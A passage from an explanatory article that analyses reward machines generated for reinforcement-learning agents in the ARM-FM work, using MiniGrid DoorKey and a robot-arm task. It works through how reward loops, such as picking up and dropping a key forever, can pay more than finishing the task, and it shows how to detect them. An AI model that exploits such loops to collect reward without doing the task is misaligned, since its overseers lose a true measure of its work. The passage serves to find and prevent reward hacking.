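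The search should also cover the other pairs the agent can reach, because a task may become impossible partway through. In one XLand-MiniGrid task, for example, a distractor object can make the goal unattainable. Ending the episode at that point saves training time.

### Cycles that pay

The last check is for loops that let the agent collect rewards without finishing the task. ARM-FM's machine for DoorKey, the MiniGrid task with a key, a door and a goal, contains a loop between its first two states.

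| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, no key | has the key | u₁ | 0.2 |
| u₁, has the key | no longer has the key | u₀ | −0.2 |
| u₁, has the key | door open | u₂ | 0.3 |
| u₂, door open | at the goal | success | 1.0 |

Suppose the agent picks up the key on its first step and then drops it and picks it up again forever, one action each time. With γ = 0.9, its return is

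0.2 − 0.2γ + 0.2γ² − … = 0.2 / (1 + γ) ≈ 0.105.

If it instead opens the door five steps after picking up the key and reaches the goal after another five, its return is

0.2 + 0.3γ⁵ + γ¹⁰ ≈ 0.726.

Finishing is clearly better. The loop is even worse than keeping the key and doing nothing, which is worth 0.2.

Now remove the penalty for losing the key. This second machine is a constructed variant, not one that Creus Castanyer and colleagues used. Every pickup now earns 0.2 and dropping the key costs nothing, so the loop is worth

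0.2 + 0.2γ² + 0.2γ⁴ + … = 0.2 / (1 − γ²) ≈ 1.053.

That is more than the 0.726 for finishing, so an agent that maximises its return would juggle the key forever.

These figures count only the machine's rewards. ARM-FM adds the environment's reward of 1 at the goal, which raises the return for finishing to about 1.075, just above the loop's return. But the MiniGrid experiments used γ = 0.99. At that value, the loop in the variant returns 10.05, while finishing returns 2.29 even with the extra reward. The check therefore has to use the discount factor from the training run.

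Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that a generated machine preserves the best policy of the original task if no cycle has a positive total reward and the final reward exceeds everything the agent can collect without finishing. The DoorKey machine meets both conditions, since its loop earns 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. But the argument is based on undiscounted rewards, so the loop is still worth slightly more than 0 at γ = 0.9. A penalty of 0.2/γ, or about 0.222, would make it worth exactly 0.

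Discounting can also change which route is best. Suppose one route in DoorKey has delays of three steps in picking up the key, five in opening the door and ten in reaching the goal. Its return from the machine is 0.672. Another route, with delays of zero, six and eleven steps, has a return of 0.673, so the agent would prefer it even though it reaches the goal one step later.

A program can find cycles with a positive total reward by negating every reward and running the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard shortest-path method that detects cycles with a negative total. A loop from a state to itself also counts as a cycle. The cart that stayed near region A and collected 2 per step had found such a loop.

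The robot-arm machine in *ARM-FM* has a cycle of three transitions with a positive total reward. Moving close to the object earns 0.2, grasping it earns 0.4, and letting go loses 0.4 and returns the machine to its first state. Each round therefore earns 0.2, although Creus Castanyer and colleagues state that all their machines meet the condition on cycles. The robots still did better with the machine in most tasks, so they generally did not get stuck repeating the cycle. Raising the penalty for letting go to 0.6 would bring the cycle's total reward to zero.
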